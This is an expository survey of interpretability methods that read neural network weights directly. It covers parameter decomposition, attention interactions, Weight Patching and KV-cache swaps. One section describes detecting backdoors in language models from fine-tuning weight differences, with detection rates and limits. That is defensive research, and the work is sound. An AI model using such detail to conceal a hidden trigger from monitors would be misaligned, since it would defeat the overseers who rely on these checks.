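The directions in a real network are unlabelled, so Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, used the vocabulary as labels. They multiplied each head's value-output product by the model's input embeddings on one side and its output embeddings on the other. This gives a table with a row and a column for every token. The entry in the "France" row and "Paris" column estimates how strongly the head would promote "Paris" when it attends to "France". To find heads that map countries to capitals, they counted how often the right capital was among the top 10 tokens in a country's row (or the top 25 for Llama models, which have larger vocabularies).

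They then checked these estimates by running the models on prompts such as "This is a document about England". In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation between a head's score and its actual output was between 0.71 and 0.95 for most of the relations they tested, including 0.85 for countries and capitals. The correlation was lower for some relations, such as mapping a word to its last letter. For that relation, it was 0.67 when the head could attend only to the word and 0.36 when it could attend to the whole prompt, which suggests that context can change what a head does.

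Elhelo and Geva got clearer results from a causal test, in which they removed heads by setting their outputs to zero. In one model, removing the highest-scoring country-to-capital heads reduced accuracy on that task from 97% to 0% but barely changed accuracy on control tasks. Removing random heads reduced country-to-capital accuracy only to 95%. The heads for turning adjectives into comparatives were less specialised, and removing them also cut accuracy on control tasks from 92% to 63%. Elhelo and Geva could choose the heads without running the model, but they had to run it to test their choice.

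In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) did something similar with CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space. They applied singular value decomposition to the value-output products in the last four layers. This splits each matrix into pairs of directions, one for reading and one for writing, and ranks the pairs by strength. They then matched each writing direction to a few phrases from a large list. One direction matched "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter".

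One test of these labels used photographs of birds against misleading backgrounds. Deleting the directions whose phrases described backgrounds raised accuracy on the hardest group of images from 47.9% to 70.6%, while deleting the same number of random directions reduced it to 45.1%. A method that labels whole heads from their activations on a large image dataset reached 68.0%, so labelling directions from the weights worked slightly better and needed no images. CLIP is a favourable case, though, because its shared space for images and text makes it possible to label image directions with text. The middle layers of a language model have no comparable ready-made set of labels.

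### Static and data-weighted interactions

A head's query-key product can combine many attention patterns, and VPD offers a way to separate them. Since it writes the query and key matrices as sums of subcomponents, their product is a sum over pairs of subcomponents. Each pair contributes

V_q(U_q·U_k)V_kᵀ

where q is a query subcomponent and k is a key subcomponent. The number U_q·U_k indicates how strongly the two interact.

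Bushnaq and colleagues adjust this number to get a static interaction strength. They multiply it by the lengths of V_q and V_k, because a subcomponent with a long U and a short V can be identical to one with a short U and a long V. They also include the rotation the model applies to queries and keys to encode the distance between tokens, so each pair has a separate strength for each distance.

The third adjustment is a sign. Reversing both U and V leaves a subcomponent unchanged but reverses the sign of U_q·U_k, so the weights alone cannot show whether the pair usually raises or lowers attention. Bushnaq and colleagues get the sign from data, by checking whether activations tend to point along V or against it when the subcomponent matters. They admit this is a slight cheat. The static measure also depends on data more fundamentally, because VPD learns its subcomponents by running the model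 on text. Gentile and colleagues likewise describe earlier parameter decomposition as data-dependent, in contrast to their own method.

The data-dependent interaction strength measures what a pair contributes on a particular text:

(V_q·a)(U_q·R·U_k)(V_k·b)

where R is the rotation for the distance between the two tokens. If the middle term is 3, V_q·a is 2 and V_k·b is 1, the pair adds 6 to the attention score. If the earlier token has no component along V_k, the pair adds nothing, although its static strength is the same. Adding up all the pairs gives the head's whole attention score, apart from the contribution of the small remainder.

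Bushnaq and colleagues used both measures to find a detector for "it" followed by a copula (a linking verb such as "is", "seems" or "remains"). The second layer of their language model has 15 live query subcomponents and 48 live key subcomponents, which form 720 possible pairs. One query subcomponent responds to most copulas, but it is usually causally important only when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb. This suggested that the subcomponent was used to find something earlier in the text. The static measure showed that it interacts especially strongly with two key subcomponents. One responds to "it", and the other responds mainly to "there" but also to "here" and "it".

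The data-dependent measure showed that, in real sentences, the pair for "it" makes the verb attend back to "it". The pair responds to "it is" whether "it" refers to something, as in "It is mine", or is just a grammatical placeholder. The key subcomponent is not important for phrases such as "he is" or "they are". The measure also showed that the verb often wrongly attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

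The static measure narrowed down the possible partners without anyone having to guess which words to put in a prompt. A patching experiment could have tested whether information about "it" reaches the verb, but only after someone had thought to compare sentences with and without "it". However, the static measure could not have shown how often the detector responds to the wrong "it".

### Reading what fine-tuning changed

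The advantage of not needing the right input is clearest with backdoors. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a secret trigger appears in the prompt, so its activations on ordinary prompts may contain no sign of the hidden behaviour. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, looked for backdoors in the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning:

ΔW = W_tuned − W_base

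They calculated this difference for two matrices in each layer and kept the 20 strongest writing directions from each. As the model ran, they measured how closely its activations aligned with these directions and flagged any alignment outside the range seen on normal traffic. Across nine backdoor set-ups, the method flagged 93% to 100% of triggered completions the first time the trigger appeared, with a false positive rate below 1%.

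For comparison, they applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, to the activations of one backdoored model. It separated triggered prompts from the others when the data included 313 triggered prompts, but not when it included only 10. The weight difference required no triggered prompts, but it only showed where to look. Zhong and Raghunathan still had to monitor activations to detect when the backdoor was in use.

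The method was less consistent on models that had been through unlearning, which is fine-tuning meant to make a model forget a topic. It detected 36% to 95% of queries about the forgotten material. Zhong and Raghunathan also examined several popular open-weight models and found signs of fine-tuning on mathematical problems, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. They confirmed findings for one model, OLMo, by checking its public fine-tuning data.

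The approach works best when the base model is available. When Zhong and Raghunathan analysed the tuned weights without subtracting the base weights, detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others. Another way to avoid needing the base model is to train a classifier on the weights of many networks. According to *Weight Oracles*, simple classifiers like this can detect backdoors, but they need either a labelled collection of backdoored models or a fixed set of features.

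Weight differences also need a baseline for comparison. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) examines stable rank, which is low when a few directions account for most of a matrix. Low stable rank does not establish that a difference came from fine-tuning. In tests on OLMo 2 1B, stable rank was 0.080 for a real fine-tuning update and 0.077 for the difference between two unrelated checkpoints, compared with 0.336 for random noise. Researchers therefore need to check that one model descends from the other before interpreting the difference between them.

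### Interactions that never happen

A large entry in a query-key product has no effect if the two directions never occur in the same text. This is a serious problem in networks with superposition, where features have overlapping directions. Suppose the two-number model also represents musical notation, with the direction (0.6, 0.8). A verb would then have a score of 6 × 0.8 = 4.8 for attending to musical notation, nearly as high as its score for "it". If verbs and musical notation never appear together in training, nothing pushes the network to remove this interaction, and the weights would show a strong connection that the model never uses.

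Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider connections like this a central obstacle to moving from explaining single examples to explaining the whole network. VPD's data-dependent measure avoids the problem by giving the connection a value of zero on every real text. But this measure relies on particular inputs, so the importance of the same weight can vary with the choice of data.

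### Nonlinearities

Nonlinear functions make weights difficult to interpret across layers. In the earlier neuron, h = ReLU(2·x1 + 3·x2), the weight on x1 is 2. On the input (1,−1), however, the sum is −1, so the neuron outputs 0 and a small change to x1 has no effect. In a transformer, a signal may pass through softmax, normalisation and the nonlinear functions in every MLP, so multiplying the matrices along its route doesn't give its effect on the output. *Talking Heads* (2024) observes that a score Elhage and colleagues proposed for measuring communication between weight matrices has been hard to interpret outside toy models.

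One response is to change the architecture. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, studied MLPs in which each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs and applies no further nonlinearity. A neuron might compute

(x1 + x2)(x1 − x2) = x1² − x2²

The expression on the right describes the neuron exactly, on every input. More generally, the layer's output in any chosen direction is

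λ1(v1·x)² + λ2(v2·x)² + …

where the directions v (eigenvectors) and their strengths λ (eigenvalues) come from the weights alone.

A few of these terms are often enough to approximate a feature's activity. In a small language model trained on simple stories, Pearce and colleagues found a circuit that reverses the sentiment of the next word after a negation such as "not". Two eigenvectors reproduced the activity of one of the circuit's output features with a correlation of 0.66. For most features across three models, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 on inputs where the feature was active.

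Bilinear MLPs perform nearly as well as the gated MLPs common in language models, but this method can't analyse a model that already uses another type of MLP. It also needs an output direction to start from. In a shallow image classifier, that can be the direction for a class such as the digit 5. In deeper models, Pearce and colleagues took their directions from sparse autoencoders, which learn them from activations, so the choice of direction depended on inputs even though the calculation within the layer did not.

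Training networks with very few connections also makes their weights easier to read. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim study models with most weights fixed at zero, but they still run these models on text to find out what the remaining weights do.

### Is zero a baseline?

Bushnaq and colleagues say that working on parameters avoids the need to choose a baseline in activation space. Nobody has to pick a second prompt or calculate an average activation, but removing a weight means setting it to zero, which is also a choice. In the one-neuron network, setting the weight of 2 to zero gave the same outputs as a path patch that replaced x1 with 0.

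The same is true of VPD's subcomponents. A subcomponent U·Vᵀ adds (V·a)U to the output of its matrix, so removing it is equivalent to an activation patch that sets the activation V·a to zero.

Zero is a reasonable baseline if V·a is zero on most inputs, because removing the subcomponent then puts the model in a state that already occurs often. If V·a is always close to 10, the subcomponent works like a constant, and removing it creates a state that never normally occurs. Replacing V·a with its average would hardly change anything in that case. Setting V·a to zero tests whether the model depends on the subcomponent at all, while setting it to its average tests whether the model depends on how V·a varies between inputs.

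Bushnaq and colleagues found a subcomponent of this kind in the last layer of their model. They were studying how the model predicts the closing bracket in "< u , v >", to which it gives a probability of 0.547. Removing all but one of the subcomponents that the circuit used in that layer's attention output matrix reduced the probability only to 0.498. Removing the remaining one, which they describe as a "bias", essentially destroyed the prediction. They think it probably does nothing sophisticated and matters because it sets the typical size of later activations.

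Normalisation is one way this could happen. The model divides each vector by the root mean square of its entries before passing it to the next block. The vector (10, 1) has a root mean square of about 7.1, so it becomes roughly (1.41, 0.14). If a researcher removes the weights that produce the 10, the vector is (0, 1), which normalisation turns into (0, 1.41). The second entry is now ten times as large as before, although the weights that produced it haven't changed. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* gives tentative evidence of a similar problem in patching, where some ways of corrupting a prompt push models outside their normal behaviour and may make the results unreliable. Later layers may also compensate for a removed weight or activation, making it look less important than it was.

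VPD depends less on zero as a baseline because it also tests partial removals. The label "unneeded" therefore often also holds for a subcomponent's average value, which another researcher might have used as the baseline. The label "important" is less secure, because the model may only need the subcomponent to stay near its usual value.

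## Can weights reveal a mechanism that spans several layers?

A network can divide one job among neurons or heads in several places. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* gives the example of a model that stores the fact that the sky is blue in neurons scattered over several layers. Patching activations in one of those layers would capture only part of the fact, but a vector over all the weights has entries for every layer, so it can include all of it.

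Take a network with one neuron in each of two layers. Both neurons read the inputs directly, and the output is their sum:

h1 = ReLU(1·x1 + 3·x2)

h2 = ReLU(2·x1 + 1·x2)

y = h1 + h2

Written as a vector, the four input weights are (1, 3, 2, 1), which we can split by input:

(1, 3, 2, 1) = (1, 0, 2, 0) + (0, 3, 0, 1)

The first part contains everything the network uses to read x1, in both layers.

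| Intervention | Output on (1,0) | Output on (0,1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 |
| Replace h1 with 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Replace h1 and h2 with 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove the part (1, 0, 2, 0) | 0 | 4 |

Patching one neuron weakens the responses to both x1 and x2 without eliminating either, and patching both neurons eliminates both responses. Removing the first part of the weights eliminates the response to x1 and leaves the response to x2 unchanged. Path patching could do the same by setting x1 to zero on its routes into the two neurons, but the researcher would first have to know that those two routes belong together. The weights from the neurons to the output, both 1, are used for both inputs, so they belong in a third part.

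This notation can describe any set of weights, even unrelated ones. The hard part is finding the right way to split the weights. There may not be one, because the approach assumes that a network's mechanisms sum to its weights, and *Interpretability in Parameter Space* leaves open whether this is true of real models.

### One hundred functions in fifty neurons

The first tests of APD used networks small enough for the researchers to have a good idea of the right answer. One network takes 100 numbers between −1 and 1 and has to compute

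y_i = x_i + ReLU(x_i)

for each of them. Each number is zero 99% of the time, so on average only one is active. The residual stream carries x_i to the output, which leaves the MLP to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. The obvious solution is to give 50 of the functions a neuron each and ignore the rest. The trained network instead used several neurons for each function and each neuron for several functions. Its answers were only approximate. When input 42 was 1, for example, the matching output was about 1.6 instead of 2.

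APD started with 130 components, to allow for some that would never become active, and learned one for each of the 100 functions. A neuron's contribution to a function was measured as how strongly it reads the input multiplied by how strongly it affects the matching output. Each component relied on the same neurons as the network did for that function, though their contributions were somewhat smaller than in the network.

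The researchers then checked the components by removing half of them at a time. In one version of the test, they always kept the components for the active inputs, and in the other they removed those too. Removing only unrelated components usually changed the output slightly, while removing the relevant ones caused large errors. However, some supposedly unrelated components also helped compute a second function, and removing them caused large errors whenever that function was in use.

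A second network had the same task, but with 25 neurons in each of two MLPs. APD again found components that matched individual functions, and these components used neurons in both layers. The ablation check gave similar results, but more components handled two functions than in the first network, and some functions needed several components.

Part of the problem was that the researchers had to set how many components APD would use. They allowed an average of 1.28 per input so that batches with many active inputs would have enough. In other batches, this left spare components, and APD split functions across them that needed only one. Lowering the average to 1 reduced this splitting but caused more components to carry out two whole functions. Limiting each component to rank one in each layer worked best and almost eliminated both faults.

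In another test, the researchers set the network's weights by hand, so they knew the right answer. This network computes four trigonometric functions, each with ten neurons that are typically spread across both layers. A function's full value exists only after both layers have added their contributions, so no earlier activation holds it. APD separated the four functions only approximately, even in an example the researchers picked from many runs. Some output weights ended up in the wrong component, possibly because APD's bias towards simple components makes a component less likely to have just a few weights of its own in a layer.

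Bushnaq and colleagues later repeated the 100-function experiments with SPD and concluded that APD had split the output weights wrongly. Like APD, SPD found a separate piece of the input weights for each function. But it divided the output weights into 50 pieces that the network needed no matter which input was active, so they amounted to a single component of rank 50. In the two-layer network, this component covered the output matrices of both layers. The small example above also has separate input weights and shared output weights.

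Bushnaq and colleagues blame APD's error on a poor choice of the number of active components. The ablation check had not ruled out the wrong split, so passing such a check is weak evidence that a decomposition is correct. SPD also worked on a three-layer network with 102 functions and 51 neurons, whereas APD had struggled with more than two layers. But SPD's results on the multi-layer networks varied with the random seed.

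What these networks compute is also somewhat uncertain. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces the one-layer network's unexpectedly good performance to noise in the residual stream. The 100 inputs travel along random directions that overlap slightly, so a little of each input leaks into the other outputs. The MLP can reduce the total error by correcting for these leaks. Without them, the network did no better than expected from computing only 50 of the functions. APD and SPD may still describe its weights accurately, since the network does use many neurons for each input. But the network isn't a clear case of 50 neurons computing 100 functions, so it is less certain that the right decomposition has 100 separate mechanisms.

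The layers in all these networks can also work in parallel, each doing its share directly from the inputs. APD and SPD collected the pieces of one computation from different layers, which is what the networks were built to test. A computation in which one layer builds on another's result may be harder to recover.

### Attention shared between heads

VPD provides evidence from a real language model, though about heads in the same layer. Each attention layer of the 67-million-parameter model has six heads, whose query weights form one matrix with a block of rows for each head. A subcomponent U·Vᵀ of this matrix reads one direction, V, and can write to the queries of all six heads through U. If U were zero in five of the six blocks, it would belong to a single head. Bushnaq and colleagues found no such case among the query and key subcomponents in the second layer, most of which had some weight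 in every head.

They consider this only indirect evidence that the heads share computations. VPD may also encourage sharing, because its losses favour using few subcomponents. If two heads read the same direction on the same inputs, using one subcomponent for both gives a lower loss than using two.

Attention to the previous token provides stronger evidence. Interpretability researchers usually attribute this behaviour to a "previous token head", and one head in the second layer fits that description, with about 60% of its attention on the previous token. But several other heads in the layer also attend to it. Bushnaq and colleagues suspected that the largest query subcomponent and the largest key subcomponent together produce the behaviour. These are causally important at 96.7% and 99.8% of token positions, respectively. In several heads, their weights interact strongly when two tokens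 are close together, and weakly or negatively when they are further apart.

Two experiments tested the pair. The first removed the layer's query subcomponents one at a time. Only removing the suspected subcomponent had a clear effect, greatly reducing attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. The second subtracted the pair's contribution from the attention scores on individual prompts, and attention to recent tokens again fell sharply across these heads.

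The second test is more specific because the same query subcomponent also works with a different key subcomponent, which responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Together they direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text. Some heads attend to a boundary a few tokens back and one attends much further back, so the heads share the computation but apply it over different distances.

Patching the heads one at a time could have shown that several of them carry information from the previous token, but not that their attention depends on the same pair of subcomponents. Patching all their outputs together would have replaced that previous-token information along with whatever else the heads were carrying.

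Bushnaq and colleagues compared the directions that the heads read from earlier tokens and found little more overlap than between random matrices, and sometimes less. They describe this as weak evidence that each head picks up different information rather than a redundant copy of the same information.

Some computations involve fewer heads. The query subcomponent in the "it is" detector has most of its weight in one head, a smaller amount in a second and very little in the others.

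### Grouping subcomponents

To describe a mechanism that spans layers, researchers have to group subcomponents from different matrices. In the toy networks, Bushnaq and colleagues already knew which subcomponents belonged together. For VPD, they introduced an explicit grouping method based on description length, the number of bits needed to record which parts of the network are active on each input.

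*Interpretability in Parameter Space* sets out the basic calculation. If there are C parts, it takes log2(C) bits to identify one of them, and a further α bits to record how strongly it is active. When two rank-one pieces are active on the same input, they cost

2·log2(C) + 2α

as separate parts, but only

log2(C) + 2α

as a single component, because one label now covers both. The drawback comes when only one of them is active. The merged component still costs log2(C) + 2α, whereas the active piece alone would have cost log2(C) + α.

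With 10,000 parts and an α of 8, merging two parts saves about 13 bits whenever both are active and wastes 8 whenever only one is. Merging is worthwhile if both are active at least 0.6 times as often as only one is. A higher α leads to more, smaller components. If α is zero, everything merges into one component, the original network.

Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully, so their groups may not be the best ones. They also rarely used the groups, because they could usually interpret the subcomponents individually.

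Bushnaq and colleagues report a component that spans two layers. It includes one subcomponent from the value matrix in the second layer and two from the value matrix in the third, all of which matter mainly at opening angle brackets. The model uses them when it predicts the closing bracket in "< u , v >". Bushnaq and colleagues also removed the attention output subcomponents that the circuit uses at the position of "v". Removing those in the second layer reduced the probability of the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.015, and removing those in the third reduced it to 0.02. The prediction therefore depends on both layers, but this doesn't establish that the three value subcomponents form a single mechanism, because they could be separate mechanisms that respond to the same symbol.

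A more basic weakness is that the method groups subcomponents only by whether they are important at the same token position. Attention moves information between positions, so the parts of an attention mechanism often act at different ones. In "it is", the detector's key subcomponent matters at "it" and its query subcomponent matters at "is", so the method cannot detect that they work together. It could easily group the two previous-token subcomponents, but mainly because both are important at almost every position.

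The bracket circuit has a similar connection between layers. The second layer brings information about the opening bracket to the position of "v", which helps trigger a query in the third layer for an earlier opening bracket. The third layer builds on the second layer's result, but the two steps involve different positions, so the grouping method would miss the link between them. Bushnaq and colleagues found this link with an attribution graph, which estimates how strongly each subcomponent influences later ones on a particular prompt.

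### Circuits and cross-layer transcoders

Activation-based methods can also produce attribution graphs, which consist of nodes and edges. Path patching can follow a route through many layers. Circuit discovery extends this by searching a graph of the network's components, such as heads and MLPs, for a small set of nodes and edges that can still perform a task when the rest of the network is ablated. Although a single activation patch acts at one place, a series of patches can map a mechanism from the first layer to the last.

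*Interpretability in Parameter Space* criticises circuit discovery for typically taking the network's parts as given, although the real mechanisms may cut across heads and neurons, and for usually reducing each connection to a single number. Some later versions of circuit discovery avoid the first problem by using learned features as nodes. VPD also learns its nodes, but its attribution graphs still have the second problem because each edge is a single number for one prompt. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that the graph alone isn't enough to calculate the model's output.

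They also argue that many published circuits are probably too small. Their evidence is the prompt "The princess lost her crown", where the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for the subcomponents needed for this prediction while suppressing the others, and found only six, which form two pathways. One carries the information that a princess is female, and the other detects the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely. With these six alone, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895.

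The six subcomponents are enough to produce "her", but they leave out the parts of the model that suppress competing predictions. An adversary that could choose which of the other subcomponents to restore, and by how much, reduced the probability of "her" to below 0.0005. When Bushnaq and colleagues included such an adversary in the search, the circuit grew to 150 subcomponents. This larger circuit was still incomplete, since an adversary could reduce the probability to 0.443.

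This is a good reason to distrust small circuits, but it has more to do with how researchers test a circuit than with whether they build it from weights or activations. The six-part circuit was made of weights. Researchers could use a similar adversary in circuit discovery to choose how strongly to ablate the heads or features outside a circuit.

Cross-layer transcoders come closer to finding a multi-layer mechanism as a single unit, because one latent can write to several layers. In the two-layer toy network, a transcoder with 100 latents could in principle represent each function with one latent that writes to both layers. This might give a neater list of functions than APD did, but it would not show how the network's 50 neurons together compute them. Because a transcoder is usually much wider than the MLPs it imitates, it can also compute things that the original network could not.

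Attention is harder for these methods. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, researchers have extended attribution graphs based on cross-layer transcoders to attention layers, but have not found units that span several heads. VPD's subcomponents span several heads by default.

| Method | How it describes a multi-layer mechanism | Relation to the original weights |
|---|---|---|
| APD | Learns each component across all layers at once | The components have to add up to the weights |
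| SPD and VPD | Learn pieces of single matrices, then group them or trace their connections | The pieces have to add up to the weights, apart from a small remainder |
| Path patching and circuit discovery | Assemble a graph of components and connections | Circuits can overlap and need not account for the whole network |
| Cross-layer transcoders | Learn latents that write to several layers, then trace their connections | New weights imitate the original MLPs |

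The components of a weight decomposition must add up to the network's real weights, which limits how much false structure they can contain. If one component includes a weight that the network doesn't have, another has to cancel it out. A circuit or a transcoder has no such constraint. But a decomposition can add up to the real weights and still be wrong, as APD's mistaken split of the output weights shows.

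APD is the only method in the table that both learns components across all layers and requires them to match the original weights, but it has worked only on toy networks. VPD decomposes one matrix at a time, so its multi-layer mechanisms depend on grouping or tracing, much as circuits do. APD and SPD both favour mechanisms that fit within a single layer, partly because of how they measure simplicity.

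Bushnaq and colleagues suggest learning rank-one pieces that extend across every matrix in the network. In their work on VPD, they propose grouping subcomponents during training instead of afterwards. This would also make the ablation test less strict, because the adversary can currently weaken each piece of a component separately, even if the pieces only make sense together.

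## Can weights show where a computation happens, apart from where its result is carried?

A unit can matter to a behaviour because it computes something or because it passes on what an earlier unit computed. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás and colleagues compare units to shared wires and look for the computation in the weights. Their example is the LSTM, a network that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a memory. Units called gates control what enters and leaves the memory. A gate can respond to the new input or to the stored state, and each has its own weights into the gate. In simplified form,

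gate = σ(w·input + u·state)

Patching the gate's activation replaces the combined result of both terms. Only the weights w and u keep them apart.

### Two operations in one network

Csordás and colleagues tested whether trained networks use different weights for different operations. They trained a feedforward network and an LSTM to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of each answer. Both operations used the same input and output units, and two extra inputs indicated which one to perform. The researchers then trained a weight mask for each operation.

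In both networks, the two masks shared more weights near the input and output than in the hidden layers. Multiplication also needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition, so even if it used every weight that addition used, only 26% of the two masks' combined weights would be shared. Csordás and colleagues suggest that some of the sharing near the input and output comes from the weights that route a problem to the right operation.

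The networks failed differently when run with a mask for one operation on problems that required the other. The feedforward network tended to perform the operation its mask was trained on regardless of the instruction, as if the rest of the machinery had been cleanly removed. The LSTM tended to produce invalid answers, which suggests that its two operations were more entangled.

A second experiment used the same operation twice. The networks received four numbers, a, b, c and d, and had to output a + b and c + d, with separate input and output units for each sum. Csordás and colleagues trained a mask for one sum, removed the weights the mask had kept, and tested the network on both sums.

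| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Those for a + b | 20% | 94% |
| Feedforward | Those for c + d | 92% | 21% |
| LSTM | Those for a + b | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM | Those for c + d | 99% | 2% |

The networks had apparently learned addition twice, because c + d survived when the weights for a + b were removed. If both sums had relied on the same hidden weights, removing those weights would have destroyed c + d too. The loss of a + b is less informative, because removing the input weights for a and b would be enough to cause it, however the hidden layers worked. The separation was less clean in the feedforward network, which still got 20% of the removed sums right when guessing would have given 1%.

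If a hidden unit took part in both sums, patching it would disrupt both, whether the network had one adder or two. But the accuracies above do not show that the two sums shared hidden units. If each sum had its own units as well as its own weights, ordinary activation patching could have shown that they were computed separately.

### Transplanting weights from a tuned model

Language models rarely have two well-defined operations to compare, so Sun and colleagues compare a base model with its instruction-tuned version. They argue that activation patching finds where information takes effect, which may be a component that only collects or amplifies earlier signals. Their method, Weight Patching, is meant to find the components whose own weights create the signal.

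The experiments covered six tasks from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. The tasks were to avoid commas, add a title, divide the answer into sections, put it in quotation marks, highlight a given number of sections, and write in capitals. The main experiments used Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-13B.

Scoring a whole generated answer is awkward because the model has to keep following the instruction over many tokens, so Sun and colleagues score an internal state, the anchor:

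1. Run the tuned model on prompts with the instruction and on the same prompts without it. Subtract the residual-stream vectors at a fixed position and average the differences, which gives one direction per layer.
2. Add each layer's direction to the base model's activations and keep the layer where this restores the most of the behaviour. By default this was layer 17 of 28 in the 3B model, 20 of 32 in the 8B model and 27 of 40 in the 13B model.
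3. Score a model on a prompt by how closely its state at that layer and position points along the direction.
4. Copy the weights of one head or neuron from the tuned model into the base model, run the same prompt and score it again.

The effect of a component is the share of the gap between the two models that its weights close:

effect = (S_patched − S_base) / (S_tuned − S_base)

Suppose the base model scores 0.2, the tuned model scores 0.7, and the base model with one neuron transplanted from the tuned model scores 0.3. The transplant closes 0.1 of the 0.5 gap, so the effect is 0.2. Transplanting a neuron copies all its incoming and outgoing weights, but transplanting a head copies only its query and output matrices, because several heads may share the same keys and values.

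Sun and colleagues compared weight transplants with activation patches between the tuned model and the base model. The prompt and the score stay the same, but the base model receives the component's activation from the tuned model instead of its weights. On the capitals task, the activation patches pointed mostly to heads in the middle layers and neurons near them, while the weight transplants pointed more to neurons in early layers.

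Testing every neuron by transplant took about 25 hours for the 3B model and 20 days for the 13B model, so Sun and colleagues used gradients to estimate each transplant's effect, which took less than half a minute. The estimate shared 80% of its top 1,000 neurons with the exact method on the 3B model but only 49% on the 13B model, so the neuron rankings for the larger models are less certain.

### Testing the source claim

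A difference in rankings doesn't establish that one list contains sources and the other contains carriers, so Sun and colleagues tested this by removing components and by transplanting them into the base model. On the capitals task, performance fell sharply when they removed a few of the heads that activation patching ranked highest, but transplanting those heads restored little of it. The early neurons chosen by Weight Patching did more damage when removed and restored much more when transplanted, as one would expect if the heads relay a signal that the neurons produce.

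The second test traced the signal backwards from the 20 heads that activation patching ranked highest. For each head, the researchers found the 200 earlier neurons whose weight changes best supported it, and compared these with the neurons Weight Patching had found directly. Averaged over the six tasks, the overlap was 34% to 37% across the 20 heads and 54% to 57% for the best-matching head. This is far above chance, since a single layer of the smallest model has 8,192 neurons, but some agreement was likely because both lists depend on the same weight changes.

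In the third test, they transplanted only the top 5% of heads and neurons from each ranking. The base models recovered a substantial part of the tuned models' performance, and the components chosen by Weight Patching consistently did better than those from the other ranking. This comparison also favours Weight Patching, because it scores both rankings by how well transplants work, which is what Weight Patching measures.

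A network with two neurons in a row shows when the claim holds. Let

h = ReLU(w1·x) and y = ReLU(w2·h)

with x = 1. In the tuned model both weights are 1, so y is 1. In one case, tuning changed only w1, from 0 to 1. In the other, it changed both weights from 0 to 1.

| Copied into the base model | Output if tuning changed w1 only | Output if tuning changed both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
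| Activation h | 1 | 0 |
| Activation y | 1 | 1 |
| Weight w1 | 1 | 0 |
| Weight w2 | 0 | 0 |

When tuning changes only w1, both activation patches restore the output, but of the two weight transplants, only that of w1 does. Weight Patching therefore correctly separates the neuron that changed from the one that relays its signal. When tuning changes both weights, neither transplant restores the output alone, so a search through single components would find no source. Real models may also contain groups of components that matter jointly. Sun and colleagues found that removing a fairly small set of early neurons could make performance collapse abruptly, although no single neuron accounted for the behaviour.

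The first case also shows a limit that searching over groups cannot remove. The network cannot work without w2, yet w2 scores zero because it is the same in both models. Weight Patching locates what tuning changed, but a behaviour may depend mostly on weights that tuning left alone. Sun and colleagues accept that their "source" depends on which two models are compared and on the choice of heads and neurons as units. The method also cannot be used with only one model.

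Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, provide evidence that a base model's unchanged weights can do much of the computation that produces a fine-tuned behaviour. A language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache, and later tokens can access earlier ones only through this cache. Loos and Eberle fine-tuned three models of up to 8 billion parameters on 12 narrow tasks, then swapped caches between each fine-tuned model and its base. When the base model received the fine-tuned model's cache, it usually adopted habits such as replying in German or refusing harmless requests. Giving the fine-tuned model the base model's cache mostly removed these habits.

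Skills such as extracting records in JSON format and parsing sentences, by contrast, barely transferred through the cache, so the new weights had to be active while the model was writing its answer. Loos and Eberle suggest that for habits such as replying in German, fine-tuning may act as a learned signal in the prompt's representations that activates an ability the base model already has. In that case, the changed weights would be the source of the signal, and the weights that produce German text would already have been in the base model. The models seemed to rely less on the cache with higher learning rates or full fine-tuning. Loos and Eberle distinguished the source from the carrier entirely by moving activations, so doing this does not always require a weight intervention.

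### Where a new fact enters

A model that has learned a new fact could retrieve it as soon as it reads a name, or only when it is about to answer. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (Nief, Reber and colleagues, 2025) argues that activation patching is poorly suited to distinguishing these cases, because a patch to the residual stream also replaces everything that earlier components wrote there.

One study switches between a model's original and fine-tuned weights as the model processes a sentence. The fine-tuned weights might be active only at the first actor's name, for example, or only in the MLPs at the last token. The chosen weights act on whatever is already in the residual stream, which is left in place. The study fine-tuned four models on invented facts about which actors had appeared together, then measured how often the correct name was among the five most likely next tokens.

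Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the last token nearly matched the fully fine-tuned model. Using them everywhere except those two positions gave accuracy close to zero. In some cases, one of the two positions was enough. The fine-tuned weights could supply the fact when the model read the name ("enrichment") or just before it answered ("recall"), and recall was stronger in Gemma and Llama 3 than in GPT2-XL and Pythia.

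A further experiment separated learning a fact from learning the kind of sentence it appears in. Language models trained on "A starred with B" often fail to learn "B starred with A". Nief and colleagues used this failure to train one model that knew the form of the sentences but not the tested facts, and another that knew both. They then moved weights from the second model to the first at the last token. In Gemma and Llama 3, moving only the attention output matrices and the MLPs worked nearly as well as moving all the attention and MLP weights, even though the query, key and value matrices then came from the model that had not learned the facts.

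In a three-model version of the experiment, where the starting model had no fine-tuning, recall also needed attention weights trained on the form of the sentences. In 2023, Geva and colleagues found that blocking attention harmed factual recall more than blocking MLPs did. The two results are compatible if attention carries information about the actor to the last token, where the output matrices and MLPs use it to retrieve the fact. Blocking attention would then harm recall by cutting off that information, even if the fact were stored elsewhere.

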